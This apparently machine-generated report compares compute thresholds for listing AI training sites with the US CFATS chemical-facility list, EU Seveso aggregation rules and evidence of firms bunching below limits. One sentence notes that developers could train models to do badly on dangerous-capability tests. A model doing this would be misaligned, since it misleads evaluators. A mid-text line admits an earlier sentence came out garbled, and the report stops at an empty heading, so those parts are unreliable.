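# Listing high-risk AI training sites by threshold, and how thresholds are evaded

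## What a threshold list is and what it can count at an AI training site

A threshold list is a regulator's register of the sites, models or firms that exceed a set quantity or score. Those on the list must give the regulator something, such as a notification or a safety plan, and the regulator usually does not follow up with the rest. Governments use this method when there are too many candidates to examine one by one. The United States used it on chemical plants from 2007 to 2023, first screening them by the amounts of hazardous chemicals they held. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the quantity is usually an amount of computation.

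*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might regulate the most advanced AI models, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Thresholds can exempt small businesses from rules. For example, US labour law excuses businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain recordkeeping duties. They can also add oversight of large ones, such as banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which the Federal Reserve must supervise more closely. The report acknowledges that every threshold is a compromise, because most risks rise continuously rather than jumping at one value, and lawmakers end up choosing something they can measure even where it captures only part of what concerns them.

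A threshold is attractive because comparing two numbers takes little expertise, and both sides can do it and get the same answer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this use of a threshold an "initial filter" and give examples from outside AI. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they pose. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts a thorough assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level. In both cases, crossing the threshold triggers an assessment but does not determine what anyone must finally do about the danger. Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be.

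### Sites, models and developers

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by running the model on enormous amounts of data. This process is called training, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A regulator drawing up a list has to decide whether to list training sites, models or companies.

A list of sites counts equipment. It measures each cluster, a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task, by its computing rate (how many operations it can perform each second) or by the electrical power it can draw. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold for computing rate alongside its better-known threshold for models. Heim and Koessler point out that such a threshold applies to anyone who has enough equipment,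 whether they use it to train models or only to run finished ones for customers. Electrical power is an even looser measure, because newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity.

A list of models is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. The EU's AI Act and several American laws use this measure, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

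A list of developers can use spending as its threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that this threshold would need updating less often because companies change more slowly than models, and that some of the worst failures are unrelated to any particular model. For example, a firm can lose a dangerous algorithmic secret to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration and leave open whether counting only spending on computing would work better.

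These lists would differ, because a developer that rents all its chips has no site to declare, and a cloud company may own several very large sites without having trained a notable model. The California report adds the option of counting a model's users or customers, which measures how far society depends on it.

### Operations, and operations per second

This report uses two units that look almost identical, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Engineers measure training compute as a total in FLOP, and computing rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed.

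Total operations are easily confused with operations per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as 10^26 operations *per second*, but the bill set it at 10^26 operations in total. Reaching that rate would take about a hundred billion of today's common AI chips.

To get from rate to total, multiply:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

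Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full utilisation.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a later chip, is closer to a real training site. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing 10^25 by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same sum for other sizes:

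| Chips (H100) | Rate achieved | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | about 289 days | about 2,890 days |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | about 29 days | about 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | about 3 days | about 29 days |

Sites use different chips, so regulators and analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing rate. Based on the figures above, an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

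A threshold on a site's size therefore does not determine the size of the model trained there. If a regulator lists every cluster above 5,000 H100-equivalents, a 1,000-chip cluster stays off the list, yet its owner can train a model past the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in under ten months. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At the lower of those rates, the compute used in the largest runs elsewhere would roughly triple in that time. A site threshold therefore helps somewhat to keep slow trainers away from the frontier, but it cannot show a regulator which models exist.

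Conversely, a site with 100,000 chips may train nothing and spend its whole capacity on inference, the computation used to run a model after training. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference, so a trillion uses would match the training compute. Popular models are used on that scale, and over a model's lifetime inference can take many times more compute than training.

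### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Everything so far concerns inputs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes input thresholds from two other kinds and gives each a different role.

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at an amount of computation. Koessler and colleagues apply it to training compute, though a cutoff for computing rate is closely related. They want the threshold to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, regulatory oversight and a few precautions, such as protecting the model's files from theft, but not to determine whether a company may go ahead with a model.

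A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do in tests, for example whether it gives real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Crossing the threshold is meant to trigger additional safety measures, up to and including a pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies based on such thresholds.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Older industries use many such limits. US aviation rules hold that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that such a limit would be ideal for AI in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a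 company facing a hard limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. They advise stating the acceptable level of risk first, working out from it which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then basing most decisions on the capabilities.

This division of labour rests on a chain of proxies that Heim and Koessler describe. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk, but it is far easier to measure than anything closer to the harm.

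Developers and regulators have largely followed the same split in practice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes developers as tying their safety frameworks to capability, and regulators as having used training compute as a stand-in for it. However, a US order of 2026 selects models by tested capability.

### The case for compute as a first filter

If capability is more closely tied to the danger, a regulator might reasonably prefer to measure it directly instead of using a proxy such as training compute, but timing is one obstacle. The California report observes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the effect on society shows only after release. A rule about how to conduct training therefore cannot depend on tests of the model that the training produces.

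Pistillo and colleagues note that evaluators have no standard method for testing what a model can do, that showing a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing it has one, and that developers could train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law covering only developers whose models display dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for such properties. This objection seems to apply to small and large firms alike.

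*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Ball and Ramakrishnan add an objection about incentives: if the law covers only developers whose models display dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them."*

Heim and Koessler's positive case rests mainly on three features of training compute. One is that it is measurable, since a developer can calculate it from the model's design or from the chips and hours used in the run. It is harder to decide what belongs in the total, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. The EU's rules count fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages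 at 10 to 20% of the total, which weakens that reason. They also ask whether computation counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved point. Heim and Koessler argue that such details hardly matter while training compute grows fourfold a year. They are right about models far above or below the threshold, but close to it a disputed 20% decides who goes on the list.

Large training runs also cost so much that developers budget the computation in advance. A regulator can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as security against theft. A site's owner likewise knows how many chips are on order long before they are switched on.

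Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can confirm a customer's total without seeing the model's design or data. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources they use, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes an opportunity to align compute-based rules with rules on the hardware. The check is weaker where a developer owns its data centre, because no outside provider keeps separate usage records.

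Cost also keeps most universities and start-ups below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs roughly $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming a rent of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic. At that rent, the 29-day run in the table would cost about $12.5 million, so their estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Compute is still only a filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts it as a useful pre-screen at the training stage but objects that existing thresholds impose no duties on inference, where developers can now gain a good deal of extra performance.

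### How a list fails

A threshold list can go wrong in five ways, and not all of them involve bad faith:

- Splitting means dividing work, stock or ownership so that each part stays below the line.
- Relocation means moving the work to a place or legal form that the list does not cover, which is easier for computing than for most industries because customers can use a data centre from another country.
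- Redesign means changing the product or the method so that the counted quantity falls below the line while the capability of concern remains.
- False or missing declarations defeat a list that depends on self-reporting, since, as Pistillo and colleagues stress, a regulator who cannot find out who has crossed a line cannot enforce it.
- A quantity that tracks danger poorly puts harmless sites or models on the list and leaves dangerous ones off, even when everyone reports honestly.

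## The US list of high-risk chemical facilities, 2007–2023

In 2006 the US Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write security rules for chemical facilities at high risk of terrorist attack. The resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), ran from 2007 to July 2023. DHS first had to find the high-risk facilities, which could be food factories, fertiliser warehouses or university laboratories as well as chemical plants. Any facility that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to declare it, and DHS then decided which of these facilities were dangerous enough to regulate.

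The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated in 2023 that about 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. It had designated about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk. Both figures come from *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

### From declaration to inspection

An appendix to the rule listed 322 chemicals, each with a screening threshold quantity and usually a minimum concentration. The quantities varied widely. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) gives the threshold for butane, a flammable gas, as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) at a concentration of at least 1%. The threshold for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon, was 15 pounds at a concentration of at least 0.09%.

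The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) laid down the steps that followed:

1. A facility that reached a threshold had 60 days to complete the Top-Screen, an online form giving its location, its listed chemicals and their quantities. A company officer, or someone the officer designated, had to vouch for the answers.
2. DHS assessed the risk. If it judged the facility not to be high-risk, the facility owed nothing more unless its stock changed.
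3. DHS placed each high-risk facility in a preliminary tier, from 1 (the highest risk) to 4. The facility then had 90 days to submit an assessment of its own weak points, which DHS used to confirm or change the tier.
4. The facility had 120 days from a further notice to submit a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as fences, access control, computer security and background checks. Facilities could choose their own measures, and DHS could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular one.
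5. Inspectors visited before DHS approved the plan and came back later to check that the facility was following it. DHS could order corrections, fine a facility that ignored the order, or close it.

To keep the list current, facilities in the top two tiers had to submit a new Top-Screen two years after DHS approved their plan, and those in the lower two tiers after three years. Any listed facility that made a material change to its operations had to update its Top-Screen within 60 days. If a facility failed to declare, DHS could presume it to be high-risk until it did. This reduced the advantage of not declaring, but only for facilities DHS knew about.

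When a facility crossed a threshold, DHS assessed its risk, but most such facilities never reached the high-risk list. For chemicals that could escape, DHS assumed that an attacker would release them on site and estimated how many people nearby would die, so the same tank could produce different results beside a suburb and in a desert. For chemicals worth stealing, it assumed that a thief would use them where they would do the most harm. Quantity still mattered a good deal, because a larger stock could usually do more damage. GAO describes the high-risk designations as based "primarily" on the quantities and concentrations that facilities held or planned to hold, but the law allowed DHS to use any information it had.

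### Counting one chemical

Even a threshold as simple as 10,000 pounds of butane needs rules about what to count, which are in sections 27.203 and 27.204 of the regulations. The table applies these rules to an invented site.

| On the site | Weight | Counted | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank of pure butane | 6,000 lb | 6,000 lb | Storage vessels count |
| Trailer of pure butane, parked without the truck that brought it | 2,500 lb | 2,500 lb | A detached trailer counts as storage |
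| Tank of a mixture that is 20% butane, with a flammability rating of 4 | 4,000 lb | 4,000 lb | The whole mixture counts |
| Tank of a mixture that is 0.5% butane | 5,000 lb | 0 | Below the 1% minimum |
| Butane in use in a supervised laboratory | 200 lb | 0 | Laboratory use is exempt |
| **Total** | **17,700 lb** | **12,500 lb** | |

The site must declare, although it holds only 9,525 pounds of butane, because the entire weight of the mixture in the third row counts. This rule applies to any mixture that contains at least 1% of a flammable chemical and has the highest flammability rating, 4. If the mixture had been rated 3, none of it would have counted, and the site's total of 8,500 pounds would have been too low to require a declaration.

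For toxic chemicals, by contrast, a facility counted only the chemical's own share of a mixture. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Security Program* also required facilities to count chemicals at risk of theft only if they were in transport packaging, presumably because they are easiest to steal in that form. For propane, facilities could ignore any tank holding 10,000 pounds or less. A site with 90,000 pounds in ten equal tanks would therefore count none of it and could escape declaration, while a site with the same amount in one tank could not.

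Facilities generally compared each chemical with its own threshold, though certain chemical-weapon agents counted together towards a limit of 100 grams. A site could therefore hold just under the threshold amount of several chemicals and have nothing to declare. An aggregation rule allowed, but did not require, DHS to treat several companies that shared a fenced area or common infrastructure as one facility. This addressed the splitting of a site on paper, but it did not cover a company that kept stock at several addresses, because the threshold applied to each establishment.

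### How many facilities passed each stage

According to GAO, about 37,000 facilities had submitted a Top-Screen by 2015, and DHS had ruled out 80% of them on the basis of that form. That April, about 2,900 facilities, or roughly 8% of those that had submitted the form, were in a final tier, and another 461 were waiting for one. Some facilities that remained after the first assessment had dropped out because their circumstances changed.

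The thresholds thus worked as an initial filter in Heim and Koessler's sense. If every facility above a threshold had been required to submit the full plan, DHS would have had more than ten times as many plans to review.

DHS struggled to review the security plans it had and to check that facilities followed them. In 2013 GAO calculated that DHS would need seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans then waiting. By 2015, faster procedures had cut the estimate to between 9 and 12 months for the 929 plans that remained. DHS began inspecting facilities for compliance with their approved plans only in September 2013, six years into the programme. Of the first 69 facilities with completed inspection reports, 34 had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure.

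### Wrong distances

The assessment depended on what facilities reported about themselves. Those with toxic chemicals had to report a Distance of Concern, the radius within which a cloud of escaped gas could kill or seriously injure people after a short exposure. DHS used this distance to estimate deaths.

GAO recalculated the distances for a random sample of the forms. Its headline estimate was that more than 2,700 of some 6,400 facilities with a toxic-release threat, or 44%, had reported the distance wrongly. To be cautious, GAO used the bottom of each statistical range for these figures. Its central estimates were 4,173 of 7,749 facilities, or 54%. At least 1,200 facilities had reported too short a distance, with a central estimate of 2,384.

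One of them held more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas used in fertiliser. It reported a danger zone with a radius of 0.9 miles, when the correct radius was at least 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the true zone was at least seven times as large as the reported one.

Many of these errors have a fairly innocent explanation. DHS told facilities to calculate the distance with an online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which they might already have used for the EPA's accident rules. Those rules let a facility account for dikes and enclosures that would contain a leak, but DHS wanted such protections left out because it was planning for deliberate attacks. A company that reused its EPA answer could easily submit too short a distance.

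The bigger problem was that DHS checked the distance only for facilities it had already classed as high-risk. An error that made a facility look safer than it was could keep it out of that group. Nobody would then find the error, even though DHS had the chemical and quantity on file and could have recalculated the distance.

Misreporting was clearly widespread, but it is uncertain how much it distorted the list, and there is little evidence that it kept many dangerous facilities off it. DHS told GAO that the assessment also used other factors, and that only one facility in the sample might be in the wrong category. From that case, GAO estimated that 85 high-risk facilities could be misclassified nationwide, with a range from 2 to 543. GAO could not check the department's answer because it had no access to the DHS scoring tool.

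### Sites that did not declare

In 2013 a fertiliser storage and distribution depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded, killing 15 people and destroying or badly damaging 193 homes. The material that exploded was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that was on the CFATS list because it can be used to make bombs.

The following year, GAO compared the federal register with state records, which were kept under different rules, according to *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019). More than 1,300 facilities had told DHS that they held ammonium nitrate. Records from Texas and Alabama, where facilities generally had to report holdings of 10,000 pounds or more to state and local authorities, showed other facilities that had not reported theirs to DHS. GAO concluded that some of these were not required to tell DHS, but that others may have ignored their duty to do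 so.

DHS made a larger comparison with EPA records in 2013 and wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed to have missed the requirement. GAO reports what came of it:

- 1,571 said they had already submitted a Top-Screen.
- 361 said the rule did not apply to them.
- 374 did not submit one for other reasons, for example because they had closed or been sold.
- 1,056 did have to submit one, and DHS classed 24 of these as high-risk, with 44 still under assessment in April 2015.

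The 24 high-risk facilities were 2.3% of the late declarers, well below the high-risk share among all declarers. This suggests that most late declarers were not hiding anything very dangerous. However, the comparison could only find facilities that had reported to the EPA, so it would miss a company that avoided every register. DHS acknowledged that it did not know how many facilities had failed to declare. DHS also asked all 50 states for their lists of chemical facilities, but only 14 had responded by the time of GAO's audit.

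DHS rarely penalized facilities for failing to report. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) counted two orders since fiscal year 2015 that involved failure to submit a Top-Screen. Those two orders and three others over inadequate security plans led to $38,691.88 in fines, less than two days of the 2015 maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. DHS preferred to work with facilities until they complied. That may well have been sensible for the facilities it could find, but it gave the others little reason to report.

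### The same chemicals under other laws

Congress let some facilities hold any quantity of a chemical without declaring it to DHS. It excluded public water systems, wastewater plants, ports and other sites under maritime security law, facilities belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments, and sites under nuclear regulation, partly because other agencies already supervised them. But a tank of chlorine at an excluded site was as poisonous as one anywhere else, and the other agencies' rules did not always cover security.

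The clearest gap was the exclusion of water facilities. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that it left more than 1,600 public water systems and wastewater plants outside CFATS. Other federal programmes covered these facilities but had no equivalent to four of the 18 CFATS standards. DHS said that most of the facilities did not have to adopt security measures that matched their level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS and the EPA assess how serious the gap was, but the EPA disagreed. The excluded facilities did not necessarily all hold enough of a listed chemical to cross a threshold.

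In January 2008 DHS extended the deadline for declarations from farms, ranches, golf courses, nurseries and parks "until further notice". Anderson still listed it as in force in 2019. The thresholds formally applied to these places, but their owners had no deadline for declaring.

### Correcting the assessment

In 2013, GAO found faults in how DHS scored risk. DHS looked mainly at deaths and left out economic damage. It treated every facility as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or existing security. For the 90% of high-risk facilities listed because their chemicals could be stolen, DHS used no information about what terrorists were likely to attempt, and for the rest it used information that was five years old.

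DHS rebuilt the method between 2013 and 2016 with help from two national laboratories and outside reviewers. In October 2016 it introduced a new Top-Screen, according to a 2018 GAO report. Facilities now supplied the basic facts and DHS calculated the area at risk, so facilities could no longer get the distance wrong. Staff also began checking almost every form by hand, and by February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 submissions from 1,799 facilities. A wrong flammability rating was a common mistake, and in the butane example that alone would decide whether the site had to declare. DHS also reviewed the old forms, identified 158 facilities whose toxic chemicals could do the most harm, and reassessed them all.

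DHS then applied the new method to 29,195 facilities and classed 3,500, or 12%, as high-risk. About a quarter of these, 889 facilities, had declared their chemicals years earlier, and DHS had assessed them and left them off the list. The new method also took 430 facilities off the list. Some of the 889 had changed what they stored, so not all were past mistakes, but they are still the best evidence that the first version of the assessment missed a substantial number of facilities that the thresholds had caught.

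DHS could improve its scoring internally, but changing a listed chemical or quantity required a formal rulemaking. In 2014, Senate critics complained that DHS had poorly justified its choice of chemicals and screening amounts. They noted that the programme covered ammonium nitrate but left out twelve other chemicals that can be used to make explosives. DHS requested public comments on possible changes that August, but by July 2018 it had not published a proposal and the appendix had not changed since 2007. A regulator that expects its thresholds to become outdated would benefit from making them easier to revise.

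### Leaving the list

A facility could get off the list by materially altering its operations and asking DHS for a new decision. DHS had to answer within 45 days. The number of facilities in a final tier fell from about 3,500 in January 2013 to about 2,900 in April 2015, and DHS told GAO that around 600 were no longer subject to the high-risk requirements.

Some of these departures were probably successes, since a plant that switches to a safer chemical or stops keeping more than it needs removes part of the danger the programme was meant to address. But a facility can also leave because it closed, because DHS rescored it, or because it sent the same chemical somewhere else. The Senate critics alleged in 2014 that CFATS was shifting risk to other parts of the supply chain. The published totals are not enough to tell how often this happened, because they count facilities and not the pounds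 of chemical each one gave up or where those went.

Suppose a plant cuts its stock of a toxic gas from 40,000 pounds to 8,000 and takes weekly deliveries instead. An attack on the plant would now release much less gas, so its neighbours are safer, but the deliveries may put more trucks on the road. If the supplier stores the other 32,000 pounds and this puts it over a threshold, it has to declare the gas, and DHS can assess the new location. If the gas is split among several warehouses that each stay below the threshold, none of them has to report to DHS.

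Splitting of this kind can reduce the danger from a gas that could escape, because one attack reaches only one site and the worst possible release is smaller. It could make things worse if the chemical is one that someone might steal, since the total available is unchanged and more of it is kept at sites that aren't required to have a security plan. A count of facilities on the list does not distinguish between these cases.

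According to GAO, DHS confirmed that a facility had removed its listed chemical before accepting a form reporting the removal. To measure displacement, DHS would also have had to track where the chemical went. GAO found in 2018 that DHS did not measure how much its inspections reduced vulnerability at the facilities that stayed on the list. In May 2019, as Anderson notes, DHS showed GAO two new measures intended to track progress at individual facilities, but GAO did not yet consider its recommendation fully carried out.

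### After July 2023

The legal authority for CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, can no longer enforce the regulations, although they were still printed in the federal code in August 2026. It cannot require a facility to declare its chemicals, assess its own weak points, follow a security plan or admit an inspector, so owners now decide how much security they need.

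CISA also lost the ability to have facilities' staff and visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Around 500,000 people were under continuous vetting when the programme ended, and over its lifetime the checks identified 13 who were on the list. Companies cannot run this check themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. In September 2026, GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

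Since CFATS ended, CISA has mostly offered advice. It runs a voluntary programme, ChemLock, but has greatly reduced it, including most of its on-site assessments. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. As of June 2026, the agency had not assessed how the end of CFATS had affected the sector's security.

The old list is also losing its value, because CISA no longer receives a form within 60 days when a facility brings in a listed chemical for the first time or doubles its stock. CISA officials told GAO that they have no means of collecting the information needed to identify high-risk facilities. When GAO tried to examine the data CISA had gathered while the programme was running, it found that the agency no longer kept the data in a readily accessible format, or in a way that reasonably ensured its quality.

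## Rules against splitting in accident law, arms treaties and banking

Under CFATS, a site could stay just below the thresholds for several chemicals and declare none of them. Accident law, arms treaties and banking rules all address this kind of splitting. They differ mainly in what they add together, such as all the chemicals on a site, the tanks that one fire could reach, or the cash that one customer pays in.

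### Adding up shares of a limit

The EU's law on industrial accidents is informally called Seveso, after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), sets two limits for most of the dangerous substances it covers. A site that reaches the lower limit must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. One that reaches the upper limit must also write a full safety report and emergency plans.

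If no substance reaches its limit, the operator divides the quantity of each one by its limit and adds the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

The directive applies if the sum is 1 or more, so a site with 40% of one limit and 70% of another has a total of 1.1 and is covered. Here is the calculation for an invented site with two poisonous chemicals:

| Substance | On site | Lower limit | Share | Upper limit | Share |
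|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromine | 8 t | 20 t | 0.40 | 100 t | 0.08 |
| Chlorine | 7 t | 10 t | 0.70 | 25 t | 0.28 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.10** | | **0.36** |

This site has the lower set of duties but not the upper. It would have neither if each chemical were counted separately.

The operator calculates separate sums for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and hazards to aquatic life. Bromine and chlorine are both poisonous to breathe, so their shares count toward the same sum. If the site held a flammable gas at 70% of its limit instead of the chlorine, the health sum would be 0.4 and the fire sum 0.7, and the directive would not apply. Separating the sums makes some sense because a poisonous cloud and a fire are different accidents, but a gas fire could also burst the bromine tank.

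Operators must count the largest quantity present or likely to be present at any one time, even if the average is lower. They must also count everything at the establishment, which means the whole location under one operator's control. Moving drums from one shed to another therefore doesn't reduce the total, but a company can still stay under the threshold by dividing its stock between separate locations.

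An operator can leave a small lot out of the site's total if it is no more than 2% of the limit (400 kilograms for bromine) and is stored where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. *Seveso II Directive Questions and Answers* (2008), a guide to the previous version of the law, confirms that this applied even if the operator kept more of the same substance in another part of the site. In principle, a site could keep a fairly large uncounted total in scattered lots, as long as each lot met these conditions.

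The limits also vary with how dangerous each form of a substance is. For ammonium nitrate, the European Union sets the lower limit at 10 tonnes for rejected, off-specification material, 350 tonnes for technical grade, and 1,250 or 5,000 tonnes for fertiliser, depending on the type. This is sensible, but it makes the classification as important as the weight. A warehouse with 300 tonnes is far above the limit if the material is off-specification, but below it if the material is technical grade or fertiliser.

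A company might also switch to a substance that the EU's classification rules do not cover. If the substance could cause a similar accident, it counts provisionally under the closest listed substance or category.

### Tanks that one accident could reach

American accident law has two overlapping programmes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced the Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added the Risk Management Program in 1996 to protect the public and the environment. The EPA's *Regulatory Requirements for Chemical Warehouses and Chemical Distribution Facilities* (2021) lists assessing hazards and running a prevention programme among the duties of a facility above a threshold under the EPA programme.

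Both agencies apply the threshold to the quantity in a single "process", which they define almost identically. OSHA (2007) includes storage and handling as well as manufacturing, and treats a group of vessels as one process if pipes connect them or if they are located where one release could involve them all. A company that splits 12,000 pounds of butane equally between two connected tanks still has 12,000 pounds in one process, which is above the 10,000-pound threshold. J. J. Keller's *Determine applicable processes*, a compliance guide, adds that tanks count together even if the company connects them only occasionally.

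Unconnected tanks can count as one process if they are close enough together, but the EPA has declined to specify a distance. EPA's *Process identification and distance between vessels* gives the example of two vessels at opposite ends of a large warehouse room, which might have to count as one process if a fire could engulf the whole room. The same distance outdoors might be enough to separate them. The EPA expects owners to use their professional judgement, perhaps after asking the local fire department.

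A fixed distance would be easier to check, but owners could then place their tanks just far enough apart to have them counted separately. The EPA's test follows the physical danger more closely, but owners apply it themselves and would usually prefer to find that their tanks are separate. EPA's *Aggregating a substance located in multiple processes* therefore advises owners to be able to document their decision.

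The US rule combines much less than Seveso does. The EPA does not add together amounts of the same chemical in separate processes at a site, or amounts of different chemicals, even in connected tanks. EPA's *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels* concludes that the programme does not apply to 6,000 pounds of butane connected to 6,000 pounds of propane, because neither gas exceeds 10,000 pounds. Adding shares of the threshold, as Seveso does, would give 1.2. If the company mixed the two gases, the whole 12,000 pounds would count and the programme would apply.

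Ownership can also divide a process. J. J. Keller's *Why can't the larger company just include my process in its RMP?* explains that a smaller company's equipment is a separate source, even when connected to a larger company's equipment at the same location, because a different person controls it. If both companies are above the threshold, both must file plans. But the same principle seems to allow two companies with 6,000 pounds each to file nothing, even though a fire could spread from one company's equipment to the other's.

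Owners of facilities below the threshold still have a general duty under the Clean Air Act to identify hazards and keep their facilities safe. A company therefore gains less by staying below the threshold, because the EPA can still hold it responsible. However, the company does not have to file a plan, so the EPA may not know that the site exists until something goes wrong.

### Firms that stop just short

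*Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds* (Desrosiers, 2018), a safety professional's conference presentation, describes keeping stock below the OSHA and EPA thresholds as common practice. Some companies stay below by only a fraction of a percent. Others rely on an exemption for flammable liquids in unpressurised storage tanks. These are one practitioner's observations and do not show how many companies do this or how much stock they hold.

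The statistical evidence comes mostly from pollution rules. Economists look for bunching, which means unusually many firms just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, looked for it in permit records for 46,348 facilities in nine US states. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant becomes a "major source" if its potential emissions reach a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. Potential emissions depend on the plant's design, its pollution controls and the hours it may operate.

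They found substantial bunching below the thresholds. In their fitted model, no plant would choose a level between 100 and about 124 tons, because the extra output would not be worth the extra regulation. These results are preliminary. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* reports similar clustering around the emissions threshold in California's carbon market.

Bunching can sometimes benefit the environment. A plant that installs a filter to cut its potential emissions from 110 tons to 99 may pollute less, though Ozaltun and colleagues leave the size of that benefit open. Bunching is worse when a score falls without any reduction in danger. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a toxic spill must hire a licensed contractor to score its severity. *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation* (Marion and West, 2023) finds that these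 scores bunch just below the thresholds for government oversight, and concludes that contractors favour the clients who pay them. A regulator that lets companies choose and pay their own assessors should probably expect the same bias.

Thresholds can also distort a regulator's measure of its own success. Massachusetts makes companies report on a toxic chemical once their yearly use reaches a threshold. In 2017 the threshold was 25,000 pounds for chemicals a company manufactured or processed, 10,000 pounds for those it used in other ways, and 1,000 pounds for a group of more hazardous substances (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2017). A factory that cut its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 could stop reporting, and its emissions would disappear from the state's data even though they had barely fallen.

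*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. Rankings that sorted facilities into four groups by performance could be wrong up to 45% of the time. Some of the missing facilities may have cut their chemical use for ordinary business reasons, so their absence does not necessarily mean they did anything improper.

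### Accidents with chemicals on no list

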